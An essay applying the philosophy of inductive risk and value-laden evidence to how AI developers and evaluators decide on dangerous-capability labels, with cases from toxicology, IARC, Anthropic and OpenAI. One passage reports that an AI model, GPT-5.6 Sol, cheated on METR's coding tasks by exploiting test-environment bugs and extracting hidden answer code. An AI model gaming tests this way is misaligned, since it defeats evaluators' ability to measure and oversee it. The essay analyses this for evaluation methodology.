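| 1 | 20 | 4.8% | 0.88 | 2.40 | Label |
| 1 | 4 | 20% | 0.88 | 0.48 | Don't label |
| 0.2 | 20 | 1.0% | 0.18 | 2.40 | Label |

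A 12% chance that a model is dangerous is more than enough to justify a label if missing the capability would be 20 times as bad as a false label. It is too low if missing the capability would be only four times as bad, perhaps because victims could repair most of the damage. If engineers find safeguards that cost a fifth as much, the standard falls from 4.8% to about 1% (bottom row), so the committee should now label a model with a 3% chance of being dangerous, which it previously would not have labeled. A developer can therefore have good reason to label more models even though the models and the evidence haven't changed.

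The middle row could also describe how a self-interested developer sees the first model. Suppose a missed capability would do 20 units of harm to society, but the developer would bear only a fifth of that harm and all of the harm from a false label. For the developer, M is then 4, so it will require a probability of 20% before it acts, while society would want it to act at 4.8%. This could happen even if the developer's evidence and arithmetic were honest.

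Ordinary institutions use very different standards of evidence. Heather Douglas observes in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* that an emergency room tries hard never to miss a heart attack and accepts many false alarms, while a criminal court tries not to convict the innocent and accepts that some guilty people will go free. Isaac Levi, one of Rudner's early critics, thought scientists should apply the same rules of inference whatever the social stakes. But a uniform standard would look odd for labels. A developer that insisted on 95% certainty for every label would be acting as if a false label were 19 times as bad as a missed capability, since 0.95 = 19/(19 + 1), and few people would say that about biological weapons.

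The formula's most important assumption is that the label alone determines the response. If the developer can restrict a model without labelling it, F/(F + M) is the standard for the restriction, and the label can have a different standard. Heron's developer could then restrict access at a probability of 5% and use the words "has crossed the threshold" only when it is nearly sure. A precautionary label separates the two standards in roughly this way.

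If a label does nothing except trigger safeguards, the standard for applying it should also be higher when the safeguards work less well, which the formula does not show. Let C be the cost of the safeguards, which the developer pays whether or not the model is dangerous. Let H be the harm an unprotected dangerous model would do, and e the share of that harm that the safeguards prevent. The expected loss is C + p(1 − e)H with the label and pH without it, so labelling is better when p exceeds C/(eH). If C is 1, H is 21 and the safeguards work perfectly, the standard is 4.8%, as in the top row. (M is 20 there because missing the capability causes 21 units of harm but avoids the 1-unit cost of the safeguards.) If the safeguards prevent only a quarter of the harm, the standard rises to 19%, and a 12% chance that the model is dangerous no longer justifies a label.

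The committee could also test further before deciding. In the top row, the better choice has an expected loss of 0.88 units, so a quick test that settled the question would be worth up to 0.88 units. Delay also has drawbacks, particularly if people inside the company are already using the model.

The standard is most awkward to apply when M is very large. If a missed capability would be 10,000 times as bad as a false label, the standard is about 0.01%. Trials like Heron's can't distinguish a probability of 0.01% from one of 0.1%, so the committee would have to label almost every model that it couldn't show to be far from dangerous. That might still be the right policy, but readers would learn little from the labels about how the models differ. A committee that finds this absurd should check whether it has overestimated M or underestimated the harm done by restricting nearly every model.

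### Judgments made before the verdict

The formula starts from a given p, but testers make many choices before a committee has a probability to consider. The philosopher Carl Hempel coined the term "inductive risk" in 1965 for the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argues that scientists take the same kind of risk earlier, when they choose a method, classify their data and interpret the results.

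Her main example is a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxin, an industrial pollutant, for two years and then examined their livers for tumours. Other pathologists re-examined the slides of the female rats' livers in 1980, for the US Environmental Protection Agency, and in 1990, at the request of the paper industry. Each evaluation of the same slides produced different numbers. The seven pathologists in the 1990 evaluation disagreed so often that they settled classifications by majority vote. Maine then relaxed its regulation of dioxin.

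A pathologist who calls every borderline growth harmless will make dioxin look safer than it is if some are cancerous, while calling them all malignant will make it look more dangerous than it is if some are harmless. Since pathologists have to classify these growths, Douglas thinks they should consider which error would be worse. Hiding which rats received which dose would normally help, because a general tendency to over-count or under-count would affect all the groups alike. But it couldn't work here because the higher doses damaged the livers so visibly that an experienced pathologist could recognise them, and the slides of those livers had the most borderline growths.

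Testers of AI models face similar choices. As Kaur points out, a measured rate of harm depends on the model, the elicitation procedure, the scoring rule, the threat model and how testers sample the answers. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) note in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* that the sample size a machine-learning benchmark needs depends on the conclusion to be drawn, since some conclusions require narrow margins of error and others need much less data. It is easy to see how consequences could shape each of these choices in testing for a dangerous-capability label, though neither work is about how they should.

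If Heron's developer gives its testers two weeks for elicitation instead of two months, it can release the model sooner but will miss more capabilities. More effort doesn't always produce better evidence for a label, though. If a team of specialists needs a year of fine-tuning to get a working protocol out of Heron, an amateur may never get one. The developer has to decide how much effort by an attacker it wants to guard against, and that decision depends partly on how bad a successful attack would be.

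The choice of task also affects which errors are likely. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) describes a test of whether a model can do research into software vulnerabilities. Testers give the model code with a vulnerability that it can exploit to obtain hidden information. A model might pass without doing novel research. A harder and more realistic task would reduce false labels, but a model could then fail for a reason that wouldn't stop a real attacker.

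Testers also have to set a pass mark. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports an argument by Righetti that a model which fails a dangerous-capability test is probably safe in that respect, while one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. That describes an easy test with a low pass mark well, and such a test makes sense as a first screen if missing a capability is much worse than applying a false label. The burden of proof matters as much as the pass mark. Suppose Heron's developer decides that a gain of 10 percentage points would be dangerous. The 95% interval from the first trial includes 10, so the developer can't show either that the gain is at least that large or that it is smaller. Heron therefore goes unlabeled if the rule is "label when we have shown a gain of 10 points", but is labeled if the rule is "label unless we have ruled out a gain of 10 points".

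The comparison group can make an equally large difference. In the first trial, 15% of novices without Heron succeeded, compared with 35% of those who had it. Suppose that 30% would have succeeded with an older model that anyone can already download. Heron then adds 20 percentage points compared with having no such model, but only 5 compared with having the older one. The smaller figure is the better guide to how much harm releasing Heron would add. But a developer that always compares its newest model with the last one could release four models in a row that each add 5 points. None would reach a pass mark of 10 points, although together they would raise novices' success rate from 15% to 35%.

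The treatment of anomalous runs can matter even more, as it did when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR was trying to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same standard software. It defined cheating as any attempt to exploit bugs in the test environment or use a strategy that the task didn't allow. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

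METR normally marks cheating attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40). When it counted them as successes, the estimate rose to more than 270 hours. When it discarded them, it got 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because it then had no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR didn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement of what Sol could do.

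A time horizon measures capability, and METR didn't use it as a danger label. It relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. But if a developer applied a danger label to any model with a time horizon above one working week, or 40 hours, its decision about Sol would depend on how it scored the cheating.

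Technical considerations alone don't settle which scoring rule is right, because each rule has a technical defect. A model that cheats on a task might also have been able to complete it honestly, so marking the attempt as a failure can underestimate its ability. Counting it as a success treats finding a bug in the test as equivalent to doing the work. The best rule depends on what the developer wants to know. Someone who wants to know whether Sol could do a month of honest research should be wary of counting the exploits as successes, but someone worried about hacking might regard them as evidence of a dangerous skill. When two rules seem equally reasonable for the purpose, Douglas's argument implies that the developer should consider which mistake would be worse. The developer can also publish all three results, as METR did.

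The seriousness of a missed capability can be counted twice. The formula already accounts for it by lowering the standard of proof, so the probability used in the formula must be unbiased. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 3%, but cautious testers score every borderline run as a success, and the committee, unaware of this, arrives at 6%. Because 6% exceeds the 4.8% standard, the committee labels the model, which it would not have done at 3%. Testers should therefore record how they resolved each borderline case, so that the committee can see how much the probability would change if they had done the opposite.

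### Consequences may set the standard but can't serve as evidence

Douglas's 2009 book *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* distinguishes legitimate from illegitimate ways for values to influence science, and she restates the distinction in *Values in Science*, a later handbook chapter. Values play a *direct* role when they are themselves reasons for a choice, as when a researcher rejects an experiment because it would make animals suffer. They play an *indirect* role when they help to decide whether the evidence for a claim is sufficient, given what would happen if the claim were wrong. Douglas allows a direct role in choosing projects and methods and in deciding how to use the results. When scientists interpret evidence, she allows only an indirect role, since a direct one would let them accept a claim simply because they would like it to be true. According to a review of the book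 in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she regards science as unacceptably politicised when values take the place of evidence.

Her rule would let the committee label Heron on a 5% chance that it has the capability, on the grounds that missing it would be so terrible, but not treat those stakes as evidence that Heron probably has it. The committee also couldn't use the launch's high monetary value as a reason to withhold the label, although it could count the money the company would lose if the label turned out to be false.

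Suppose a label also brings the developer some benefit B, such as a larger security budget, whether or not the label is true. The expected loss from labelling falls to (1 − p)F − B, and labelling now has the lower expected loss when p exceeds (F − B)/(F + M). With F at 1 and M at 20, a benefit of 0.5 lowers the standard from 4.8% to 2.4%. A benefit of 1.5 makes it negative, so the developer would apply the label even if it were certain that the model was harmless. If only the losses from error count, and both errors carry some loss, the standard lies between 0 and 100%, so strong enough evidence can always change the decision.

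Elliott (2011), in *Direct and Indirect Roles for Values in Science*, doubts that the distinction between direct and indirect roles is clear. He finds at least three versions of it. The first is the logical point that values can't make a hypothesis more probable but can help set the rule for accepting it. The second distinguishes believing a claim from accepting it as a basis for action. The third distinguishes between kinds of consequences, which is how he thinks Douglas mostly uses it. But it is unclear which consequences count as "direct". If scientists wrongly declare a pesticide safe and people get cancer, the cancers follow quite directly from their statement, yet they are also a consequence of error. Contrasting intended consequences with consequences of error doesn't quite work either, since a true claim can have effects that nobody intended.

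Elliott also asks why only the consequences of error should count. On his reading, Douglas relies on the view that scientists, like everybody else, must avoid causing harm through recklessness or negligence but needn't produce the best possible results. A consequentialist, who judges actions entirely by their results, would tell scientists to weigh all the good and bad results of making a claim, including the benefits of making a true one, and the distinction would then have no role.

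Elliott doubts that anyone could enforce the distinction, even if it is sound. He imagines a regulator who dislikes the chemical industry and chooses a statistical model that tends to overstate how toxic chemicals are. The regulator's motive may be to avoid clearing a dangerous chemical, which Douglas allows, or to cost the industry money, which she doesn't. The choice of model is the same in both cases, and the regulator might not know which motive was stronger, while outsiders would know even less. The same problem arises when an AI developer gives its testers only two weeks. The developer might believe that a longer delay would do more harm than good, or it might just want to launch.

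Douglas replies that the distinction is first of all a logical one, about whether values help to judge if the evidence is sufficient. She also thinks that observers can learn a good deal by watching how people respond to new evidence. A concern about the risk of error should matter less as the uncertainty shrinks. Someone who never changes his mind must either care to an extreme degree about only one kind of error or be using values in place of evidence, and Douglas says we should stop relying on him in either case. Elliott, who had anticipated part of this reply, objects that such a pattern may take years to emerge, and that a stubborn scientist can always insist that the remaining risk is too serious.

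Elliott seems right about enforcement for scientists in general, but developers could make it easier in their own case. If Heron's developer published its standard of proof, its pass mark and its rule for scoring cheating before it saw any results, outsiders wouldn't need to know its motives to check whether it had followed them. The developer could still choose a self-serving standard, but critics could see it and argue about it. Elliott suggests that groups including members of the public and affected organisations examine how values are influencing the research, and the published rules would give such a group something definite to discuss.

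Other philosophers would replace Douglas's rule. Elliott (2013), in *Douglas on Values*, focuses on researchers' goals rather than the roles that values play. As Douglas describes his proposal, a scientist who needs a fast answer more than an accurate one may choose the faster test, provided he makes that priority clear. Hicks (2014) argues that Douglas's distinction doesn't adequately separate legitimate from illegitimate influences in the two cases he examines, and that philosophers of science should draw more on ethics. Douglas worries that, under approaches like these, people might reject a well-supported theory because they find it unwelcome. For labels, that worry would apply to a developer with admirable goals as much as to a greedy one.

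Another reason to keep Douglas's limit doesn't depend on her view of negligence. If readers know that a developer labels a model when it puts the chance of danger above 4.8%, they can infer from a label that the developer's estimate is above 4.8%. If the developer also counts benefits that it would get from any label, true or false, and doesn't disclose them, readers can't infer anything about the probability. A consequentialist has to count that loss of information too, because people who can't learn anything from a warning have little reason to heed the next one.

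## Can evaluators report only the evidence and leave the label to others?

Heron's committee needed a standard of proof because it had to decide whether to apply a label. Its evaluators might avoid that decision by reporting only that Heron has a 12% chance of having crossed the threshold. Somebody else could then weigh a false label against a missed capability, and people who disagree about which is worse could all use the same evidence. Several philosophers have defended this division of work, mostly in reply to Rudner and Douglas. They were writing about science in general, and none discusses AI labels.

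### Reporting a probability

Rudner argued that scientists accept hypotheses and must therefore make value judgments. In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) replies that no single value judgment could suit everyone who will use a hypothesis, so scientists shouldn't accept or reject hypotheses. They should instead work out how probable each one is on the available evidence and leave the decisions to the people who have to act.

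Jeffrey's main example is a batch of polio vaccine. Testers find no active virus in a sample, which makes it probable that the whole batch is safe. A doctor who wants to inoculate a child needs a higher probability than a vet who wants to inoculate a pet monkey, but the statement "this vaccine is free from active polio virus" doesn't show which of them will use it. If the testers accept the statement once and for all, their standard may be wrong for one of the two. If they use the strictest standard anyone could want, the vet might reject vaccine that was good enough for the monkey. Jeffrey thinks the testers can either give both people the same probability or make a separate decision for each use.

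People can act on a probability without first accepting a claim as true. Jeffrey imagines someone who thinks there is an 80% chance that the ice on a lake will hold. If she would enjoy skating as much as she would dislike a soaking, the expected value of trying is 0.8 − 0.2, which is positive, so she should skate even if she hasn't accepted that the ice is safe.

Heron's evaluators are in much the same position as the vaccine testers. Suppose a university wants to run Heron on an isolated computer, while the developer is considering publishing the weights, which would be irreversible. If a missed capability would be four times as bad as a false label in the university's case and 20 times as bad in the developer's, the standards of proof are 20% and 4.8%. At a 12% chance of danger, the university can run Heron, but the developer should not publish the weights. Both can use the 12% figure if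 the evaluators report it, whereas a single verdict of "dangerous" or "not dangerous" would mislead one of them.

Rudner anticipated this proposal in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. He replied that a scientist who settles on a probability p has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is p, which again requires a value judgment. Jeffrey answers that it is no more a scientist's job to accept hypotheses about probabilities than to accept any others. That seems right about belief, since someone can be 12% confident without first accepting a claim about how confident to be.

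Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* (2012), tries to complete Rudner's reply by appealing to the difference between private and public decisions. A member of Heron's committee may simply find herself about 12% confident, but the committee has to decide when to stop testing and which figure to publish. How much these decisions matter depends on who will use the figure. If the evidence would support any figure from 10% to 14%, the university and the developer will make the same choices whichever one the committee publishes. But if it would support any figure from 3% to 6%, the committee's choice could determine whether the developer releases the weights.

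Steele also generalises Rudner's assumption about how scientists must report their results. Advisers often have to fit their beliefs into coarse categories defined by someone else. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), for example, uses "unlikely" for probabilities up to 33% and "very unlikely" for those up to 10%. A committee whose evidence supports a range of 8% to 12% has to choose one. "Very unlikely" may reassure readers too much, while "unlikely" may alarm them because it also covers a probability of 30%. The evidence can't settle which misunderstanding would be worse. Most capability labels have only two or three categories, so translating beliefs into them loses even more information.

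Jeffrey lists serious difficulties with his own view. It needs a satisfactory theory of how probable a hypothesis is on given evidence, and it would be hard to apply even with one. It also looks nothing like ordinary science, since textbooks state Maxwell's equations as laws without giving a degree of confirmation. He concedes that these difficulties may be fatal to his view, but he doesn't think they would make Rudner's view correct.

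The first difficulty is probably the worst for AI evaluators. Heron's committee reached its original 60% by discussion, and an equally competent committee might have said 30%. Hatchwell's *Individual values and inductive risk* renews the defence of Jeffrey using theories of rational belief, but a committee can't work out from a better theory of belief alone how often a model's help in a test would carry over to a real attack.

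Some statisticians would do without such probabilities. Abraham Wald proposed working out each rule's expected loss under every hypothesis and choosing the rule whose worst result is smallest. Suppose a developer must either label every model or follow its test results, and a missed capability is 20 times as bad as a false label. By Wald's criterion, the developer should label every model if the tests miss more than 5% of dangerous ones, even if dangerous models are extremely rare. Jeffrey objects that people who reason like this act as if nature were trying to hurt them. He allows that extreme caution is sometimes wise, but says that nobody has explained when. Using the criterion also requires deciding how bad each error is, so it doesn't remove the value judgment.

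### Hedging until nothing is in doubt

Betz (2013), in *In defence of the value free ideal*, thinks philosophers have been too quick to assume that being open about uncertainty means giving probabilities. The critics he responds to argue that scientists must accept or reject plain hypotheses to advise policymakers. When the evidence is uncertain, the critics say, scientists can't do this without choosing how much risk of error to tolerate, and neither logic nor evidence fixes that choice. Betz finds the argument convincing if scientists have to give plain answers, but he denies that they do.

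Evaluators can instead report a range of values, repeat the analysis with several models, or attach conditions to their conclusions. Heron's evaluators could avoid taking a position on which significance level to use by reporting that the first trial shows a benefit to novices at the 5% level but not at the 1% level.

Douglas had replied to this kind of proposal that scientists must still judge whether their statement of uncertainty is accurate enough, and that this judgment also depends on the consequences of error. Betz answers that they can keep weakening the statement until it is as well established as "coal burns" or "Africa is larger than Australia", which people rightly take for granted when making decisions. In the extreme case, scientists can admit that they have no idea what a policy would do, and that admission will be well supported.

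Betz's example is the IPCC's guidance to its authors, which distinguishes six states of knowledge. In the lowest, scientists understand a process poorly and should report only that. In the next, they know whether a quantity will rise or fall but not by how much. In the four higher states, they can give, in ascending order, an order of magnitude, a range, a probability or a full probability distribution. If authors can't justify a statement at one level, Betz would have them move down to a weaker one. Heron's evaluators would belong near the bottom of this scale. Heron's first trial gave an interval from almost no benefit to more than a tripling of success, so they know the effect's probable direction but little about its size.

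Betz is probably right that evaluators can always find a statement that is beyond reasonable doubt. But weaker statements are less useful for telling models apart. "It is consistent with what we know that this model could help an amateur make a weapon" fits almost any probability, as does "cannot rule out", and a developer with a standard of 4.8% needs a number. Betz acknowledges the worry that policymakers may ignore heavily qualified advice or make worse decisions because of it. He says the critics who raise it haven't supplied detailed evidence, and that it needs investigating.

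Evaluators who hedge also still have to choose which of unlimited true statements to report. "The model succeeded in three attempts out of ten" and "the model failed in most of its attempts" can both be beyond doubt, but they will give readers different impressions. Publishing everything is hardly practical, since an evaluation that involves ten choices with two reasonable options each has 1,024 combinations to run and report. *Managing Values in Science* (2025) argues more generally that scientists can't in practice separate the value judgments from their work and leave them to somebody else. Betz accepts that scientists may lack the resources to identify and report every uncertainty, but thinks they should still get as close to the ideal as they can.

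He wants the ideal because he thinks elected institutions should set a society's goals, and experts who build their own values into the evidence take some of that power away. This is a good reason for a government scientist to leave those values out. It is weaker when the decision passes to an AI developer, because company executives then decide how much risk is acceptable. If evaluators hedge everything, the executives can choose whichever reading suits them.

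### One standard for every audience

Other defenders of value-free evidence let scientists make plain claims but don't want them to choose the standard those claims must meet. Isaac Levi's *Must the Scientist Make Value Judgments?* (1960) separates accepting a hypothesis as true from acting on it for a practical purpose. A person can believe that a vaccine is safe and still refuse to inject it without another test. Someone who seeks only the truth can follow the standards of inference that all scientists share. Levi allows that those standards may reflect a view about how serious mistakes are, but he argues that a scientist who has committed herself to them isn't free to adjust them to her own values.

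This works best when acceptance has no automatic consequences, so it would apply to a label only if the developer separated the finding from the restrictions, as it does with a precautionary label. Somebody would still have to choose the shared standard, because AI testing has no long-established one. Whoever writes the rules would then make the value judgment instead of the individual evaluator.

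Stephen John favours a fixed, high standard for scientists' public claims. *Inductive risk and the contexts of communication* (2015), which uses research on neonicotinoid insecticides as its case, treats the argument from inductive risk as a claim about what scientists owe to the people they inform. An adviser with one client can ask what that client stands to lose, but a scientist who speaks in public can't, because farmers, beekeepers and regulators all hear the same statement and have different stakes in it. If scientists assert only what would satisfy even demanding listeners, everyone can rely on what they assert.

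When scientists do more than report the evidence, they may settle uncertain questions by values that their audiences don't share. John (2019) describes this danger as misalignment in *Epistemic risk paternalism*. The problem is acute for danger labels. A biosecurity official would want to hear about a 5% chance that Heron can help make a weapon, while a hospital that might lose access to a useful model would want much better evidence before anyone called it dangerous. Neither can tell from the label alone whose standard the developer used.

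But a high standard works badly when leaving a dangerous model unlabeled can do serious harm. Suppose evaluators call a model dangerous only if they are 95% sure, and they test 100 models, each with a well-calibrated 12% chance of having the capability. They will call none of them dangerous, although about 12 are. If developers treat the lack of a label as clearance and each missed capability does 20 units of harm, the expected harm is 240 units. If each unnecessary restriction does one unit of harm, restricting all 100 models would do about 88 units.

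This doesn't refute John, because people can act on claims that scientists haven't established. *The Politics of Certainty* argues that policymakers should sometimes do so, and treats the precautionary principle as a rule about when they may. It also suggests that fairness gives them reasons to be very reluctant to act on such claims. A developer could combine these ideas by saying that a model "has the capability" or "lacks the capability" only when the claim meets a high standard, and by restricting some models for which neither claim does.

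If evaluators had to be 95% confident before reporting either that a model has a capability or that it lacks it, they would report "not established" for every model whose probability of having it is between 5% and 95%. An official who wants to restrict models above 20% couldn't tell which of these to restrict. For catastrophic capabilities, evaluators can therefore use a fixed standard for the plain public statement, but the people deciding on restrictions also need the probability.

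### Two attempts at separation

American regulators faced a similar problem in the early 1980s, when critics accused them of shaping the science on toxic chemicals to fit the policies they wanted. *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, a 1983 report by a committee of the US National Research Council, responded by distinguishing risk assessment, estimating how much harm a substance does, from risk management, deciding what to do about it. An assessment had four parts: whether the substance can cause the harm, how the harm varies with dose, how much of the substance people are exposed to, and an overall description of the risk. Managers would then consider the assessment along with costs, technology and politics.

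The committee wanted agencies to publish a written assessment before they decided whether to regulate. Outsiders could then check an agency's estimate of cancer deaths separately from its decision, and accept one while objecting to the other. But the committee rejected proposals to move risk assessment into a separate organisation, and it didn't claim that assessment was free of policy. It identified dozens of points at which the science was inconclusive and assessors had to choose between plausible assumptions.

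One such choice concerns low doses. Suppose 1,000 units of a chemical a day give tumours to an extra 10% of rats, and people are exposed to one unit a day. If risk is proportional to dose, and people respond as rats do, one extra person in 10,000 will get a tumour. If doses below 10 units are safe, nobody will. Rat experiments can't practically settle which assumption is right, because detecting an effect of one in 10,000 would take a huge number of animals. The committee recommended that agencies write guidelines for these choices, so that assessors wouldn't make them afresh for each chemical. The Environmental Protection Agency's 1986 cancer guidelines made a cautious, roughly linear assumption the default. This default still involved a value judgment, but the judgment was now public and applied to every chemical alike.

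The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, tries for a sharper separation. Its expert groups classify substances and activities by the strength of the evidence that they can cause cancer, and leave it to others to estimate the size of the risk and decide on any regulation. In 2015 it put processed meat in Group 1, "carcinogenic to humans", which also includes tobacco smoking. The experts meant that they were about equally sure that each causes cancer, but many people wrongly took them to mean that bacon is as dangerous as cigarettes.

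Unlike IARC's categories, AI developers' levels usually describe how severe a capability is rather than how sure the developer is that a model has it. OpenAI's High and Critical levels are examples. To report evidence as IARC does, a developer would need a second scale for certainty, on which a weak but demonstrated capability would rank above a catastrophic one that was only suspected.

The best-known test of IARC's approach was glyphosate, the world's most widely used weedkiller. In March 2015 an IARC group classified it as "probably carcinogenic to humans". That November the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) concluded that it was unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard. Both conclusions were about hazard, so the common explanation that IARC assesses hazard and EFSA assesses risk can't fully account for the disagreement.

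The two bodies had made different choices about the evidence. IARC considered only publicly available studies, while EFSA also used unpublished ones that manufacturers had submitted. IARC examined commercial weedkillers containing glyphosate as well as the pure chemical, but EFSA's conclusion covered only the chemical. They also interpreted some of the same mouse studies differently. IARC gave weight to tumour rates that rose with dose, while EFSA discounted them, partly because direct comparisons with the untreated mice weren't statistically significant and the rates fell within the range seen in untreated mice in other studies.

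Each choice has a scientific defence but also favours one kind of error. Leaving out unpublished industry studies protects against biased evidence that nobody can check, but it may discard good evidence of safety. Requiring significant differences between individual groups reduces false alarms but misses more real effects. Values therefore mattered whether or not either body discussed the economics of farming.

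IARC also could not keep its classification separate from regulation. California law requires the state to list substances that IARC places in certain groups, and the state added glyphosate in 2017. Because the law attached consequences to the category, IARC's experts were in effect applying a label, whatever they intended. Evaluators of AI models could be in the same position if a law or a developer's policy automatically tied restrictions to their test scores.

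### Three successes in ten attempts

In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed a simulated 32-step cyberattack in 3 of 10 attempts. This report is close to what Jeffrey and Betz recommend. It gives a count that hardly anyone could reasonably doubt. People who think AI companies are reckless and people who think the danger is exaggerated can both use it.

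Whoever assigns the label still has to judge how uncertain the success rate is and how much repeated attempts would help an attacker. With only ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. If attempts are independent, an attacker who can try ten times has a 97% chance of at least one success when the true rate is 30%, but only a 52% chance when it is 7%.

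The label also depends on how well success in the simulation predicts success against a real organisation. Suppose two officials accept 30% as the success rate in the simulation. One thinks real defenders would stop nine out of ten attacks that succeed there, which leaves a 3% chance per attempt. The other thinks they would stop half, which leaves 15%. Over 20 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 46% by the first official's estimate and 96% by the second's. The officials could have identical values and still disagree in this way, because the disagreement is about computer security. The institute's testers are probably better placed than either official to judge who is right.

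Even a perfect estimate of that rate wouldn't determine the label, because the developers define their thresholds differently. OpenAI would still have to judge whether the model opens new routes to severe harm, and Google DeepMind would have to judge how much harm it would add. None of Anthropic's four thresholds is specifically about cyberattacks, so a model with an alarming result might not cross any of them.

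Before the institute could count results, it made its own choices, including whether to treat a run that stops at step 31 as a failure. A pass rate that ignores partial success counts that run the same as one that stopped at step 2. This is sensible if only a complete attack does damage, but misleading if a human hacker could complete the remaining steps. Publishing how far each run got would help readers concerned with either case, and it takes much less work than running every possible version of the test.

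Evaluators can therefore leave the label to others, but if they report only the raw count, others must also judge whether the model meets a stated threshold, a factual question that evaluators are unusually well qualified to answer. Evaluators could estimate the probability that it does, with a range and the assumptions that affect the estimate most. An official who reads "between 40% and 70%, depending mainly on how well real networks are defended" still has to choose a standard of proof, but doesn't have to guess what three successes in ten mean for a network outside the laboratory.

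## Is a label a statement of fact or an institutional act?

Suppose Heron's developer announces, "Heron has crossed the threshold." If this is a description, we should ask whether it is true. If it is an official act, like an appointment or an order, we should ask whether the developer had the authority to perform it and followed the right procedure.

The philosopher J. L. Austin began *How to Do Things with Words* (1962) with a similar contrast but later abandoned it, as Ortmann recounts in *But what is ‘Performativity of Science’?* Austin first separated utterances that report facts and can be true or false, such as "the door is open", from utterances that perform actions and can only succeed or fail, such as placing a bet. But reporting a fact is also an action. Someone who says that the door is open may be informing a guest or reminding a child to shut it.

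Austin therefore distinguished three things that a speaker does. The locutionary act is saying words with a certain meaning. The illocutionary act is what the speaker does *in* saying them, such as warning or promising, and it depends on shared conventions. The perlocutionary act is what the speaker brings about *by* saying them. When the developer announces that Heron has crossed the threshold, it performs the illocutionary act of applying a label, and it may also perform the perlocutionary act of frightening customers. The company's rules make the announcement count as applying a label, but they don't determine whether customers are frightened.

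People can also use the same words to perform different acts. In Ortmann's example, an epidemiologist who says a disease's reproduction number is above 1 may be warning a minister, submitting a claim to reviewers or reassuring colleagues that a model works.

Three of Austin's classes of illocutionary act matter for labels. A *verdictive*, such as a diagnosis, gives a finding on something that is hard to be certain about. An *exercitive*, such as an order, uses a power. A *commissive*, such as a promise, commits the speaker to future action. Austin saw that an official finding can resemble an exercise of power. A cricket umpire who gives a batsman out makes him out, but the decision can still be right or wrong on the evidence.

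John Searle, who developed Austin's theory, called such cases assertive declarations. An ordinary assertion is supposed to match the facts, while a declaration such as "I resign" makes itself true. A baseball umpire who calls a runner out is claiming that the fielder tagged him in time, and the call also settles the runner's status, even if a replay shows that he was safe. Searle adds that an umpire can lie when making a call, but nobody can lie by resigning, because a resignation doesn't report an earlier fact.

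A label that states a finding works much like an umpire's call. It can take effect even if it is wrong, and a correct label can still be improper if the people who issued it guessed or broke their own rules.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI wrote

Labels for AI models are usually less direct than an umpire's call of "out". In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections aimed mainly at misuse for weapons of mass destruction. The company called this a "precautionary and provisional action" and wrote that it had not yet determined whether the model's capabilities required those protections.

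Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 the ASL-3 label partly because of how the model performed. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Opus 4 did clearly better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on tests that stand in for weapons work, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. But after releasing Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic had already decided to give its next most advanced model the ASL-3 protections, even if it hadn't yet determined that they were necessary, because it wanted to be prepared and to start improving them. The label is therefore weaker evidence about Opus 4 than it would have been if Anthropic had relied on the test results alone. In the same document, Anthropic did firmly conclude that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4, the next level up.

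It is also unclear how much choice Anthropic had. Its policy at the time required the stricter protections if a model had reached the threshold *or* if Anthropic had not determined that the model was sufficiently far below it. Since Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 needed ASL-3, the policy, read literally, might already have required those protections. Anthropic instead called the decision proactive and said its policy allowed it to err on the side of caution.

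A commenter on the forum post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* was slightly confused about how a model that has reached ASL-3 differs from one that Anthropic treats as if it had. The protections are the same, but in the second case Anthropic claims to know less and can reverse its decision more easily, since it reserved the right to remove the protections if it later found that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

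OpenAI took a similar approach two months later with ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and use software for its user. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) states that OpenAI "decided to treat this launch as High capability" in biology and chemistry. OpenAI defines High as being able to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could do this.

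The evidence was mixed. On ten very hard biology questions, the agent answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for OpenAI's earlier o3 model. It did no better than earlier models at troubleshooting virology experiments. Seven outside experts saw substantial potential for it to help people with laboratory experience, but they also found mistakes that could set a semi-experienced person back by months. OpenAI gave most weight to the possibility that several small gains could together take a model over the High threshold, since its previous models were already close.

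That is a good reason for caution, but the lack of "definitive evidence", like "cannot rule out", gives readers little idea of how likely the model is to have crossed the threshold. OpenAI could have written the same sentence about a model it thought was 90% likely to have done so. It reused almost the same wording for gpt-5-thinking.

News coverage of the ChatGPT agent label shows how easily readers can mistake one kind of act for another. Fortune (2025) reported the label as a finding, telling readers that the model *can* give novices meaningful assistance. It had the definition of High right but missed the words "treat as". Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) presented the label as a warning. The security non-profit NTI came closest to what OpenAI wrote, praising the company in *Risky Business* for classifying the model as High even without definitive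 evidence. OpenAI made Fortune's mistake likely by using "High" for both a finding and a precaution.

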